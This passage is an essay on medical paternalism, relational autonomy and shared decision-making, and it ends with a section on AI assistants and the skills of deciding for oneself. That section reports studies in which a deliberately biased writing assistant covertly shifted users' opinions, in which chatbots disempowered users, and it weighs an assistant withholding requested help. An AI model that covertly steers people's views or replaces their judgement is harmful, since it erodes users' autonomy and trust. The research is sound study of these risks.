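Suppose a doctor standing in for Susan had read her careful notes and made the same decision. If good information were all that mattered, this doctor would be as justified as Susan. A defender of maternalism has to say that it also matters how someone got her knowledge. Susan has seen how Brad behaves when he is frightened, and he has come to trust her. But he presumably trusts her to tell him the truth about his results. If he later notices the date on the report, he may wonder about every normal result she has given him.

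The strongest point against Susan is that, before the tests, she could have asked Brad whether he would want to hear any bad news before or after his exam. That question would have given nothing away, and it became awkward only once she had the results. Her delay is easier to forgive than a stranger's would be, but she still wronged Brad, and knowing him so well made it easier to ask.

### Appealing to a person's own values

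Susan might say that she was protecting what Brad himself cares about. Ben-Moshe (2023), in *Internal and External Paternalism*, distinguishes this kind of paternalism from the kind that imposes someone else's values. Paternalism is external when, for example, a doctor gives a Jehovah's Witness blood against his will because society thinks his religion is mistaken. It is internal when the standard comes from the person's own values, either those of his "true self", the convictions he holds most deeply, or those of his "ideal self", the convictions he would have if he were more imaginative or more consistent. Evidence about the true self usually comes from a person's past, and evidence about the ideal self from what he may come to think.

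Ben-Moshe's main case is Mr R., a father of three who is paralysed from the neck down after a fall from a horse and can't breathe without a ventilator. A few days after the accident, he asks his doctors to disconnect the ventilator. He has full capacity. But two years earlier he had imagined this very accident and told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. An intern thinks the trauma has distorted Mr R.'s identity and the doctors should refuse.

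Ben-Moshe thinks internal paternalism is easier to justify than external paternalism, particularly if the person could come to accept the standard by thinking it through. He adds safeguards:

- The intervention must not damage the person's ability to deliberate.
- The doctors, or others such as relatives, must know the patient well and talk to him at length.
- They should keep explaining themselves to people who can hold them accountable.
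- If Mr R. has talked the matter over for a long time and still wants to die, they should concede that he may mean it.

Ben-Moshe doesn't claim that doctors should practise internal paternalism, since the risks may outweigh the benefits.

The last safeguard matters most, because without it a doctor could keep appealing to a true self that Mr R. no longer recognises. But Mr R.'s past is poor evidence even at the start, because he was healthy and only imagining paralysis when he said that he would never prefer death. If the ideal self is the one who can imagine a situation more fully, Mr R. may already be closer to it on the ventilator than he was when healthy. His true self and his ideal self could then support opposite decisions, and the doctors would have to choose between them.

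Ben-Moshe also describes the intervention as simply not granting Mr R.'s request. This understates its seriousness, since Ms B sued her hospital for trespass because it wouldn't grant the same request. Her living will was evidence that she meant it, while Mr R.'s remark to his wife is evidence that he might not. This difference could justify asking him to wait for a few weeks, but it less clearly justifies keeping him on the ventilator if he won't agree to wait.

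It is also easy to misjudge when someone has lost touch with his own values. In *Caring, minimal autonomy, and the limits of liberalism*, Agnieszka Jaworska discusses Lazaroff, a patient of the surgeon Atul Gawande, whose choice contradicted the values he professed. Gawande wrote that Lazaroff "chose badly" and suggested that doctors may sometimes intervene in such choices. Intervening is tempting because Lazaroff seems to have bypassed his own autonomy. Jaworska replies that a person can choose against his values and still exercise autonomy, if the choice comes from something he cares about. The choice may then deserve the highest level of protection against paternalism.

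Jaworska's argument counts against one of Ben-Moshe's suggestions. He thinks that if a Jehovah's Witness suddenly agrees to accept blood, the change gives us some reason to doubt that the choice is fully autonomous. He also imagines a Witness who says both that he most values obeying God, even if it means dying, and that he most values seeing his daughter graduate next spring. Suppose this man asks for the transfusion. He hasn't changed his religion, and if pressed he might say that he was doing wrong. On Jaworska's view, his love for his daughter can make the choice his own. If the doctor withheld the blood out of loyalty to the man's professed beliefs, the man would die for a rule he had just decided to break.

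## What does relational autonomy ask of patients and clinicians who decide together?

Most patients never reach the point where a doctor must overrule them or give way. They talk with their doctors first, and these conversations can change what they want and how much they trust their own judgment about it. Clinicians have tried to build a routine on the claim that care supports agency, so medicine is a good place to test that claim.

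### From a signature to a conversation

On the simplest view of consent, a doctor explains a treatment, answers questions and asks the patient to sign. Rechenmacher (2025), in *Care in palliative care*, gives the usual conditions for an autonomous decision: the patient makes it intentionally, understands the relevant information, and has not been coerced, deceived or manipulated. A decision can meet all these conditions even if the doctor takes no interest in what the patient hopes to get from the treatment. Dove, Kelly and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond individualism*, think that clinical practice and research still rely on the ideal of the self-sufficient chooser, which relational theorists reject.

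The UK Supreme Court moved the law away from the simplest view in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, was expecting a large baby. Diabetic mothers have a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders will stick during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention this because she thought the chance of serious harm was very small, and that women who heard about the risk would ask for caesareans, which she didn't believe were in their interests. The shoulders stuck, and Montgomery's son was born with cerebral palsy.

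The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about the material risks of a treatment and about reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. The judges added that doctors don't fulfil the duty by routinely demanding a signature. Doctors may still withhold information that would seriously damage a patient's health, but not to stop her making what they consider a bad choice.

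The obstetrician closely fits step 3 of the Kantian charge, since she foresaw what her patient might choose and prevented it by saying nothing. The ruling also calls for something like the attention care ethicists recommend, because a doctor can't know what matters to a patient without getting to know her a little. But in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) the same court left it to doctors, judging by professional standards, to decide which alternatives are reasonable, so patients have a right to hear only about the options that pass that judgement.

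### Team talk, option talk, decision talk

Shared decision-making developed in the 1990s in response to two models that *Towards a shared and supported decision-making model* (Pujol, Foley and Hogan, 2025) describes as paternalistic and consumerist. In the paternalistic model the doctor decides what is best, and in the consumerist model the doctor supplies information and the patient chooses. In shared decision-making, clinician and patient exchange information and preferences and decide together.

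*A three-talk model for shared decision making* (Elwyn, Durand and colleagues, 2017) breaks deciding together into steps that a busy clinician can remember. Suppose a retired postman has a worn knee and could have it replaced, do exercises or rely on painkillers.

1. *Team talk.* The clinician tells him that there is a choice to make, offers to help him make it and asks about his goals. The suggested script is "Let's work as a team to make a decision that suits you best". The postman says that he misses his allotment.
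2. *Option talk.* They compare the options, including the harms and benefits of each. The clinician might say how many people in a hundred are still in pain a year after surgery, which tells him more than "some people".
3. *Decision talk.* The clinician asks what matters most to him for this decision, and they look for the option that fits. If he wants to kneel among his vegetables, surgery may disappoint him, because many people find kneeling difficult on an artificial knee.

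The clinician listens closely throughout, and the conversation can return to an earlier step or be spread over several visits. The postman may have arrived wanting an operation because his neighbour had one. The talk is meant to move him from that initial preference to an informed one.

Elwyn and colleagues revised an earlier version of the model by consulting 19 specialists, 153 members of interested groups and 316 doctors. Some objected to the word "team" because patients don't think of themselves as belonging to a team of health professionals. Elwyn and colleagues kept it to reassure people who fear being left alone with a choice. But only seven of the 153 described themselves as patients, so we can't tell from the consultation whether patients find the word reassuring.

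Clinicians also tend to concentrate on option talk and skimp on team talk and decision talk. *How shared is decision‐making in multidisciplinary tumour conferences with patient participation?* analysed meetings where cancer specialists discussed cases with the patients present. Option talk made up 78% of what people said, decision talk 17% and team talk 5%. The professionals told patients that the decision was theirs, but they often presented a single option and never explicitly invited patients to join in. In *Examining How Technology Supports Shared Decision-Making in Oncology Consultations*, clinicians who liked the model said that in practice they didn't separate option talk from decision talk. Merging the two may be harmless if the patient interrupts, but if he doesn't, nobody learns about his allotment and the clinician relies on their own idea of what he needs his knee for.

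### Anna, Janet and the rest of the time

In *Supporting Patient Autonomy*, Entwistle, Carter and colleagues (2010) argue that bioethicists have concentrated too much on the moments when patients choose treatments. Ordinary care also affects how patients see and value themselves and how capable they are of governing their lives. On a relational view, clinicians can therefore support or undermine a patient's autonomy before they discuss treatment, and even when there is no decision to make.

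McLeod's case of Anna, the woman who miscarried at six weeks, shows how this happens. Her partner was loving but couldn't help her through it, and she knew nobody else who had miscarried. She told herself that it was only six weeks, that she hadn't lost a baby, and that perhaps she shouldn't be so upset. McLeod explains her confusion with Sue Campbell's theory that people often can't be sure what they feel until others recognise the feeling. If everyone treats the loss as trivial, Anna may wonder whether she is grieving, angry or feeling the effect of hormones. She distrusts only her sense of what she feels, but she will need to consult her feelings if she has to decide whether to try again.

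Nobody in Anna's story makes a decision with her, so nobody could get a step of the three-talk model wrong. Another of McLeod's cases involves a doctor directly. Janet had charted her cycle so carefully that her GP accepted the charts as evidence of pregnancy. When she started to bleed, he examined her and questioned whether she had ever been pregnant. She began to doubt her knowledge of her own body, felt guilty for misleading him and worried that he thought she was neurotic. An ultrasound then showed that she had been right.

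The GP had some reason for doubt, since two pregnancy tests were negative. But he could have said that early tests are unreliable, that her charts were some evidence and that a scan would settle it. This would have given her the same facts without making her feel foolish for trusting herself. In *Self-Trust and Reproductive Autonomy*, McLeod argues that we can't understand the limits on women's reproductive freedom without seeing how much autonomy depends on self-trust. A hospital can check whether a doctor disclosed a risk much more easily than it can check whether he left a woman less sure of what she knew.

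Supported decision-making puts a similar idea into law. The term comes from the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006). In a typical arrangement, an adult with impaired capacity chooses one or more people she trusts to help her reach and express her own decisions. The helpers start by presuming that she can decide. They may explain information, remind her what she preferred in the past or interpret her gestures. For example, a niece might help a woman with dementia choose between two care homes by visiting both with her and noticing that she relaxes in the one with a garden. The decision is the woman's own, whereas in shared decision-making the clinician is also a party to it.

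This partly answers Kong's objection that respect, on Darwall's account, depends on psychological competence. If people can be competent with help, a doctor who finds a patient confused has to ask what help she has had before deciding that her wishes don't settle the matter.

### Mrs Mia

Pujol and colleagues think dying patients need both methods, because illness and fear often leave them unable to take part in a shared decision without support. They work through a case combined from several real ones.

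Mrs Mia is 75 and has advanced digestive cancer. Staff who know her describe her as independent-minded. She lives alone and hasn't seen her son, who lives abroad, for several months. After several episodes of confusion she goes into hospital, where doctors find no sign of a stroke and rule out more chemotherapy. Fluids clear much of the confusion. Her son rushes to her bedside, sleeps in her room, feeds her, massages her and helps her walk. When he asks about a third course of chemotherapy, the oncologist says it would be unreasonable now but he would consider it if she improved.

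Her pain gets worse, and she agrees with the ward doctor to start morphine. It relieves the pain, but she becomes confused again. Her son asks the weekend doctor to stop the continuous dose, explaining that his mother doesn't want to be drowsy. The doctor thinks pain relief should come first, but as a compromise he leaves her with single doses only. Her mind clears and the pain returns. The nurses find the son intrusive, and some say he is hostile when they give her morphine. Mrs Mia never disagrees with her son, and she also agrees to everything the doctors suggest.

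He lets only one nurse be alone with his mother. The nurse reports that when she gives Mrs Mia a dose of morphine, they sometimes exchange a conspiratorial smile and agree not to tell him. As Mrs Mia weakens, a doctor restores the continuous dose and adds more sedation. The son cries, admits he feels guilty and blames the oncologist for giving him false hope. Mrs Mia sleeps and seems comfortable, and he keeps asking for extra fluids.

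Pujol and colleagues find two obstacles to a shared decision. Mrs Mia is too ill to take much part, and her son and the staff distrust each other. Pujol and colleagues suggest that the son's anger protects him from guilt, and that the staff's low opinion of him protects them from their distress at Mrs Mia's pain. The trusted nurse probably succeeded because she responded to his grief and ignored his hostility. The paper recommends relieving Mrs Mia's symptoms enough for her to take part, and then bringing patient, family and professionals together repeatedly. It also notes that over three weeks the son dealt with so many doctors that he had to begin again with each one.

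This account is perceptive about the son and the staff, but it gives too little weight to the smile, which is the best evidence anyone has of what Mrs Mia wants. She seems to have wanted the morphine but not to have wanted to upset her son by saying so. If that is right, she would be very unlikely to speak freely in a meeting with him in the room. Somebody should have asked her alone, on a morning when she was lucid, how much drowsiness she would accept for less pain and who should speak for her when she was confused.

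The weekend doctor compromised between his own opinion and the son's on a matter that Mrs Mia had already settled with the ward doctor. She may well have changed her mind once she knew how morphine felt, but if so, the doctor needed to hear that from her. Both men cared about her, but they substituted their judgement for hers. Rechenmacher would call an act care only if its intention matches the patient's, and would otherwise call it paternalism. This distinction is a useful reminder to find out what the patient intends, though that is hard with Mrs Mia, who says yes to everybody.

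The most disputable part of the model is its account of the patient's good, which Pujol and colleagues describe as "a common good emerging from the encounter itself". They think professionals also suffer when a patient's choice conflicts with their idea of good care, and that this suffering can erode the professionals' autonomy. Hospitals should look after their staff, but if staff distress has a place in the discussion of Mrs Mia's morphine, she has to accommodate their feelings as well while she is dying. Pujol and colleagues add that patients keep the final authority. This condition protects her, but it doesn't follow from their account of good deliberation.

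Pujol and colleagues also draw on Gómez-Vírseda and colleagues' (2019) systematic review of 50 ethics papers on end-of-life care, and sort the meanings of relational autonomy into three. Some writers mean the slow work of finding out what one wants when illness has unsettled it. Others mean that, when people decide, they consider those whose lives are bound up with theirs, as Mrs Mia may have done. A third group means something that patients achieve through cooperation. The reviewed papers were arguments, so they show what ethicists mean by relational autonomy but not whether patients fare better under it.

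### What the trials measured

The best evidence about helping patients to choose comes from trials of decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or websites that set out the options and help people think about which features matter to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), a Cochrane review, covers 71 decisions across 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants. The trials compared an aid with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing.

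| Outcome | Trials | Participants | Effect of the decision aid (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 107 | 25,492 | 11.9 points higher (10.6 to 13.2) |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 25 | 7,796 | 1.94 times as likely (1.61 to 2.34) |
| Informed choice that matches the person's values | 21 | 9,377 | 1.75 times as likely (1.44 to 2.13) |
| Passive role, with the clinician in control | 21 | 4,348 | 0.72 times as likely (0.59 to 0.88) |
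| Regret about the decision | 22 | 3,707 | No clear difference |
| Length of consultation, aid used during it | 8 | 2,702 | 1.5 minutes longer (0.8 to 2.2) |

These are good results for a leaflet. The evidence that decision aids improve patients' knowledge is strong, and people given an aid were about a quarter less likely to leave the decision to the clinician. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health* reports only moderate confidence that aids help people make choices that match their values, because few of the trials provided results for this. The search for trials ended in March 2022.

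The match with values is the outcome closest to autonomy, but the figure of 1.75 does not measure it alone. The review counts choices that are both informed and in line with the person's values, so an aid could raise the score just by teaching people more. *Clarifying Values*, a review of trials of exercises that ask people directly what matters to them, found that the exercises made choices that conflicted with people's values four percentage points less common, a real but small effect. Only one of the trials in *Effectiveness of Interactive Digital Decision Aids in Prenatal Screening Decision-making* checked the match, and it found 94.2% with the aid and 92.7% without. None of these trials measured how involved the patient was.

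*Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids*, an older review of 86 studies, noted that the Cochrane figures then available did not cover whether aids helped patients to recognise that they had a decision to make, or to discuss their values with a clinician. These are roughly the tasks of team talk and decision talk, so the trials mostly provide evidence about the step that clinicians already do.

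They also accept a patient's values as given. Pujol and colleagues discuss a case from Foo and colleagues (2024) of a 63-year-old woman with terminal bone cancer who has lost a leg below the knee. She has always put her family before herself, and she asks her doctors to withdraw life-sustaining treatment so that she won't burden her daughter, a single mother of two. If she completed a decision aid, wrote that not being a burden mattered most and then refused treatment, a trial would record a perfect match between her values and her choice. Mackenzie would ask whether she thinks her own wishes count at all. Anna wouldn't appear in the trial's figures, since she had no treatment to choose.

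In *Relational autonomy in breast diseases care*, Shih, Rapport and colleagues (2018) recruited ten patients and eight clinicians at one private hospital in New South Wales. A study like this can describe how relationships affect a woman's choice, but not how often they do so or how much a change in her care would help.

### Families, deference and time

If relationships help make a decision someone's own, a family can present its pressure as part of the relationship. Clinicians can't prevent this by excluding relatives, because patients may need their support. Mrs Mia's son did more for her comfort than most of the staff. Clinicians can routinely see patients alone, so that nobody has to ask for it, and treat what relatives report as evidence to check with the patient.

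Foo's patient shows that the pressure may not come from the family. Her daughter wants her to have every possible treatment, but the mother asks the doctors to talk to her daughter and let her decide. Foo and colleagues would help the mother explore her life story until she and the team understood what her choice meant to her. They think that clinicians have no time to change a dying woman's attitude to herself, and that requiring such a change would deny autonomy to many patients. Pujol and colleagues agree that this change can't be a precondition for autonomy. A more modest step would be to get the daughter to tell her mother plainly that she wants her to live. The mother might still refuse treatment, but she would no longer have to guess what her daughter wanted.

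Many patients ask their doctor what to do, and some doctors, anxious to respect them, decline to answer. *Relational autonomy in end-of-life care ethics* reports Walter and Ross's view that doctors sometimes use this "hyper-respecting" of autonomy as an excuse to avoid difficult conversations. *A review of contemporary autonomy* warns that patients may be left with burdens of choice they can't cope with.

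A clinician can give advice without taking over the decision. If the postman says "You choose, doctor", she can reply that she would try the exercises, because he wants to kneel, and ask whether that sounds right, so that he can still object. Elwyn and colleagues say that shared decision-making can include people who want information without the whole responsibility. The *Montgomery* judges also accepted that a patient may choose not to hear about the risks. But researchers running a trial would probably record the postman's deference as passivity, and so as a bad outcome, even if it was what he wanted.

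Lack of time is a better excuse for neglecting some of these demands than others. A decision aid hardly lengthens a consultation, and Janet's GP only needed to say a different sentence. Continuity takes a lot of staff time, because the same few people have to look after Mrs Mia for three weeks and have hours set aside to talk to one another. Pujol and colleagues blame the lack of time on staff turnover, bureaucracy and economic pressure. But managers have a financial reason to find the time, since Entwistle, Cribb and Watt (2012), in *Shared decision-making*, note that advocates of the practice also expect it to save money by sparing patients treatment they don't want. The savings could help to pay for longer conversations, but they also give hospitals a reason to support patients more readily when they are inclined to refuse treatment.

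Influence of this kind is hard to detect because it looks like help. Pujol and colleagues observe that human supporters, unlike memory aids, have beliefs and interests of their own, and that a doctor who dominates a conversation can still call the decision shared. *Informed Consent in Perinatal Care* lists an American survey of 2,400 women that examined whether those who felt pressure from clinicians to have an induction or a caesarean were more likely to have one. Even a strong link would be hard to interpret, since doctors presumably press hardest when they think the procedure is necessary.

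One safeguard is to let patients choose and dismiss their supporters, although a woman who depends on her son for her meals can't easily dismiss him. Another is to ask supporters to state their own views openly. Neither would remove the supporters' influence, but an observer can still ask whether the patient had a chance to answer. Mrs Mia's son could tell her that he can't bear to see her so drowsy. That would put a lot of pressure on her, but she could reply that she can't bear the pain. When he tells the weekend doctor instead, she has no chance to reply.

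## Do AI assistants strengthen or weaken the skills of deciding for oneself?

A patient who has had a good talk with her doctor may handle the next one better, because she has practised saying what matters to her. People who consult an AI assistant every day could get a great deal of this practice, or lose it. To tell which, we need to know what deciding for oneself involves. Diana Meyers describes it in detail as a set of skills that people learn.

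### Autonomy as something people learn to do

Meyers (2013), in *Personale Autonomie ohne Transzendenz*, starts from the ordinary idea of someone who lives by her own standards and does what she "really wants", which may differ from what she happens to want today. Meyers rejects the view that these real wants come from a true self beneath the influence of parents, schools and advertisers. She doubts that anyone could strip away all social influence, and thinks a person who managed it would be at the mercy of whatever was left.

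She proposes instead that people are autonomous when they use certain skills to work out how to live. Self-discovery is finding out what one feels, wants and cares about. Self-definition is deciding which of these to keep and what sort of person to become. Self-direction is acting on the result, even when other people push the other way. Meyers calls the whole repertoire "autonomy competency". In her chapter of Veltman and Piper's volume she lists the skills it takes:

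1. Introspection, which includes judging how well one understands one's own feelings.
2. Communication, which gives a person the benefit of what others know and advise.
3. Memory for relevant experiences, including other people's and those in books.
4. Imagination, to picture what one might do or become.
5. Reasoning, to compare these possibilities.
6. Self-nurturing, which means keeping one's balance after mistakes and trusting that one can carry on.
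7. Volition, to resist pressure to conform and to stick to one's goals.

On this view, the authentic self consists of the skills of deciding for oneself and what people arrive at by using them, so it keeps changing. Asking for advice is one of these skills, so a person who consults a chatbot before a hard decision hasn't handed over the decision just by asking.

Meyers compares two invented students. Martin's father is a doctor, and his parents have taught him to feel deeply guilty when he disappoints them. At college he excels in science and picks the easiest courses in everything else. He finds medical school gruelling and often pointless, but it never occurs to him to examine these feelings. At forty he is a respected and wealthy surgeon. Sharon's father coaches tennis and hopes she will love it too, but he is careful not to push her. She wins a sports scholarship. Each term she asks herself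 which courses appeal to her, and whether to try one that doesn't or that may be too hard. She comes to dislike the rivalry in the team, considers the money, asks the financial aid office about other funding, and leaves the team. She decides to become a physiotherapist and specialise in sports medicine.

Sharon's choices of courses are examples of what Meyers calls episodic autonomy, in which a person asks what she really wants to do in a particular situation. Programmatic autonomy concerns how she wants to live, and it produces a life plan. The plan can be a rough sketch that she keeps revising, so Meyers denies that only educated people with a taste for planning can be autonomous. Life plans also explain how people can act autonomously without stopping to think. When the coaches try to tempt Sharon back, she turns them down at once, and her refusal is still autonomous because it follows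 from her own life plan.

A person can have one kind of autonomy without the other. Martin may make excellent, independent decisions in the operating theatre without ever having decided to be a surgeon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Meyers thinks that an oppressive upbringing harms programmatic autonomy more than episodic autonomy. A girl who is taught that marriage matters more than a career may reason very well about other things but not about whether to have a career.

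Meyers thinks parents foster these skills by using them in front of their children and often letting the children use them. Children pick them up without being able to explain them, much as they learn to walk. Upbringing can also develop some skills at the expense of others. Western girls have tended to learn emotional perceptiveness, which helps with self-discovery, but less of what self-definition and self-direction require. The reverse is probably true of boys. A woman raised this way could know exactly how she feels about her job without ever asking what she would like to do about it.

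### How satisfying a wish can weaken the wisher

If people learn these skills through practice, then without practice they can presumably lose them or never develop them. So help can give someone everything she currently wants and still leave her less able to work out what she wants.

*The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) describes one way this could happen. They expect assistants to get better at predicting what people will do and to "intercept" their initiatives by acting first. They discuss a definition by Gabriel and colleagues, on which an assistant acts for a user in line with her expectations and avoids surprising her. Suppose Sharon had had such an assistant, and each term it had enrolled her in courses like those she had enjoyed and done well in. She would have liked her courses, and she would have had no complaint on any particular day, because the assistant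 would never have overruled her. But she would probably not have asked whether to try something that didn't appeal to her, and she might still be playing tennis.

The example is less worrying if Sharon can tell the assistant to suggest something unexpected, and Gabriel and colleagues do allow assistants to propose new ways of acting if they ask permission. Schiller and colleagues also concede that people avoid many distractions when an assistant saves them from opening their email to find an address. Sharon might use the time saved to think about her future. Schiller and colleagues' argument is conceptual, so it can't show how often either happens. It does suggest checking whether the help removes a chore or a moment when someone would have asked herself a question.

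### Governing oneself within one field

Most research on AI and skill concerns particular kinds of work. For such work, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) offer the concept of domain-specific autonomy in *Autonomy by Design*, meaning the capacity to govern oneself within a field of skill. They divide it into skilled competence, the ability to make informed judgements in the field, and authentic value formation, the ability to form values and preferences about it that are genuinely one's own. A radiologist needs the first to recognise a tumour and the second to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more tumour.

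Some writers think AI can damage competence immediately as well as over time. People can see the cracks in a shovel, and radiologists learn to notice when a patient in a scanner hasn't held his breath. But a wrong answer from an AI system usually looks just like a right one, so the user loses her sense of when to be careful. Over the years she may also forget how to do the work herself.

Values are harder to protect. Buijsman and colleagues argue that a change in someone's values can be authentic only if she could in principle become aware of it, because otherwise she can't judge whether it fits who she is. Values absorbed unnoticed from parents can meet this modest condition, since people can ask as adults where their ambitions came from. It is harder to notice, even in hindsight, that thousands of helpful answers from an AI assistant had a slight slant.

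Losing a skill is not always a harm. Calculators have made people worse at mental arithmetic, but this rarely matters, because people who have learned arithmetic keep a feel for numbers and calculators seldom fail. A programmer who forgets how to write code unaided may also be better off overall if she does better work with an assistant.

Her loss need not affect her autonomy competency, because skill at a task is different from skill at governing oneself. Martin has plenty of the first. Meyers gives the example of a woman who, by other people's standards, raises perfect children or writes great novels. She may be perceptive, resourceful and tenacious, and still not be living autonomously if she never asks whether this life expresses her own desires and values. So a study finding that people get worse at mathematics is little evidence about whether they are getting worse at running their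 lives. A few skills, such as finding the words for a difficult conversation, belong to both groups.

### What people lose when AI does the task

The evidence about task skills is the stronger of the two. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. They randomly assigned classes to practise mathematics with books and notes, with a chatbot like ordinary ChatGPT, or with a tutoring version told to give hints and withhold the answer. All the pupils then took an exam without help.

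In the practice sessions, pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than those with only books, and pupils with the tutor did 127% better. In the exam, those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than the pupils with books. Those who had practised with the tutor did about as well as the pupils with books, so even the tutor produced no measurable lasting gain. Pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't realise that they had learned less, which is the failure of self-monitoring that worries Buijsman and colleagues. The experiment covered four sessions at one school, with a model from 2023. It measured what pupils failed to learn, so it can't show that anyone lost a skill they already had.

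Adults seem to be affected similarly when the material is new to them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a software library that none of them knew, and let half of them use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the assistant group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assistant group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Shen and Tamkin worked with Anthropic, which sells an assistant to programmers, so the result at least did not suit the company. But the sample is small and the quiz came straight after the task. Someone who used the library every day for a month might catch up.

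The best-known evidence on whether AI erodes established skills comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They looked only at examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without the AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

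If routine use of AI caused this fall in detection, doctors missed adenomas in some patients that they would have been able to spot a few months before. However, the study compares two periods, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between them. It also can't show whether doctors lost the ability to see adenomas or got used to a machine pointing them out and looked less hard without it. The second problem might disappear after a week's practice.

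Confidence can decline with or without a decline in skill. Buijsman and colleagues report research in which financial professionals who relied on decision-support systems said they knew less about their customers and about how to do the work unaided. They also cite studies in which doctors became less sure of their own diagnoses. Such a loss of confidence comes closer to a loss of autonomy competency, since Meyers counts trust in one's own capacity to carry on among the skills involved. But a doctor who becomes less sure of her diagnoses can still trust herself to decide whether to move house.

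### What happens to values and decisions

Few studies address the skills of self-government directly. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote short posts about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had biased for or against social media. Their posts tended to match its bias, and so did the opinions they gave when asked afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing views, and 30% when it conflicted with them.

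This is good evidence that an assistant can shift a person's opinion without their knowledge. But opinions about social media are hardly central to most people's lives, and newspapers and friends shift them too. The experiment also didn't test whether people became less able to form opinions. Buijsman and colleagues postulate that small shifts of this kind accumulate over years of use.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated system to rate about 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 between users and Anthropic's assistant Claude. The system rated each conversation's potential to disempower the user by distorting her beliefs about reality, replacing her value judgements, or leading her to act against her own values. An example of the third is someone who asks for a message to a partner and sends it word for word. The system found severe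 potential for distorted beliefs in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations, distorted value judgements in 1 in 2,100, and distorted action in 1 in 6,000. Milder forms appeared in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70.

Severe cases are rare, but even 1 in 6,000 is a lot of people when an assistant has millions of users. In one set of conversations that users chose to rate, the potentially disempowering ones got higher ratings than the rest. That fits the idea that help can please someone and still harm her ability to decide, and it means a company can't rely on satisfaction scores to detect the problem.

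The figures describe only potential, as a model judged it from the text of conversations with one company's users. They don't show what people did next or whether anyone became less able to decide. A woman who sends a message she didn't write has let something else choose her words once. If she does it for two years, she may no longer know how she would have put things herself, but a study of single conversations can't detect that.

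For *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, Liu and Ishfaq (2026) interviewed 17 chatbot users in the United States between April and July 2026. The participants were aged 20 to 25 and had mild or moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression. Each chose two of four situations, such as telling someone close about their distress or being in the middle of a quarrel, and arranged cards to show what they would want a chatbot to do and what they would want other people to do.

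Several participants described using chatbots in ways Meyers would recognise as practice. One told the chatbot how a difficult person usually behaves, planned what to say and how to end the conversation if necessary, and then put it in his own words. Another had learned how to structure a disagreement with her family and no longer copied the chatbot's wording. Others used the chatbot as a judge. One man apologised after it told him he was in the wrong. At other times its agreement made him more confident before he confronted someone, although he had given it only his side. A woman stopped taking her medication after researching it with a chatbot, and didn't tell her doctor how she had reached the decision.

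The interviews also suggest that people must already have these skills to get good help from a chatbot. One participant had to work out in advance which advice would upset her and tell the chatbot to avoid it. Another found that the chatbot picked up her tone and gave extreme answers, so she had to argue with it while distressed. People who know themselves well may therefore gain more from a chatbot than those who need the practice most. Liu and Ishfaq can't establish this from seventeen interviews, and they measured no outcomes.

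There is fair evidence that AI can keep people from learning a task, and some evidence that it can erode what experts already know. It is reasonable to worry that AI erodes the skills of self-government, but nobody has yet tested this for long enough to find out.

### Hints, questions and help that fades

The Turkish experiment is the clearest evidence that design matters, because the same kind of model did harm in one version and little or none in the other. But besides giving hints, the tutor had the correct solutions and pupils' common mistakes in its instructions, whereas the ordinary chatbot often got the problems wrong. Some of the benefit may have come from accurate help rather than the hints.

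The programmers who asked the assistant to explain things, or made sure they understood the code it had written, averaged 65% or more on the quiz, while those who left the work to it averaged less than 40%. Shen and Tamkin didn't assign people to these approaches, so keener programmers may have chosen the better one. Still, everyone had the same assistant, which suggests that how a person uses an assistant can matter as much as its design.

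Buijsman and colleagues recommend giving people work of their own rather than having them mainly correct a machine's work. In one study they cite, management consultants who started from an AI's draft produced reports whose problem-solving was 23% worse than when they wrote the reports themselves. In a Swedish breast-screening study, one radiologist and an AI system read each scan separately, and either could refer the patient for further tests. This improved detection and saved time. The radiologist went on reading scans as before and would probably keep her skill, though the study didn't set out to measure this. For values, Buijsman and colleagues suggest "positive friction", small interruptions that prompt people to reflect, which they admit needs more testing.

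Liu and Ishfaq's participants wanted help that decreases as they improve. One compared this to taking the training wheels off a bicycle, and another thought the chatbot might stop responding when the same question kept coming up. None of the experiments tested this kind of help, or whether hints or questions make people better at deciding how to live.

Meyers describes education programmes about female genital cutting that worked by engaging women's introspection and imagination. One invited women to explore their feelings about their sexuality. Another asked them to imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but belonged to other cultures. The organisers no doubt hoped for a particular conclusion, but the women could come to a different one. An assistant could do the same for a man who wants to write to his estranged brother, by asking what he hopes will happen when the letter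 arrives.

### Is it paternalistic to hold back help?

But the man asked for a letter. If the assistant could write a good one but asks him questions instead, because its developers think he ought to learn to express himself, then they have substituted their judgement of his good for his own. This is the Kantian charge again, and it has some force even though the developers want to strengthen his ability to decide. Someone who can't get a letter written until he has reflected on his feelings may reasonably feel managed.

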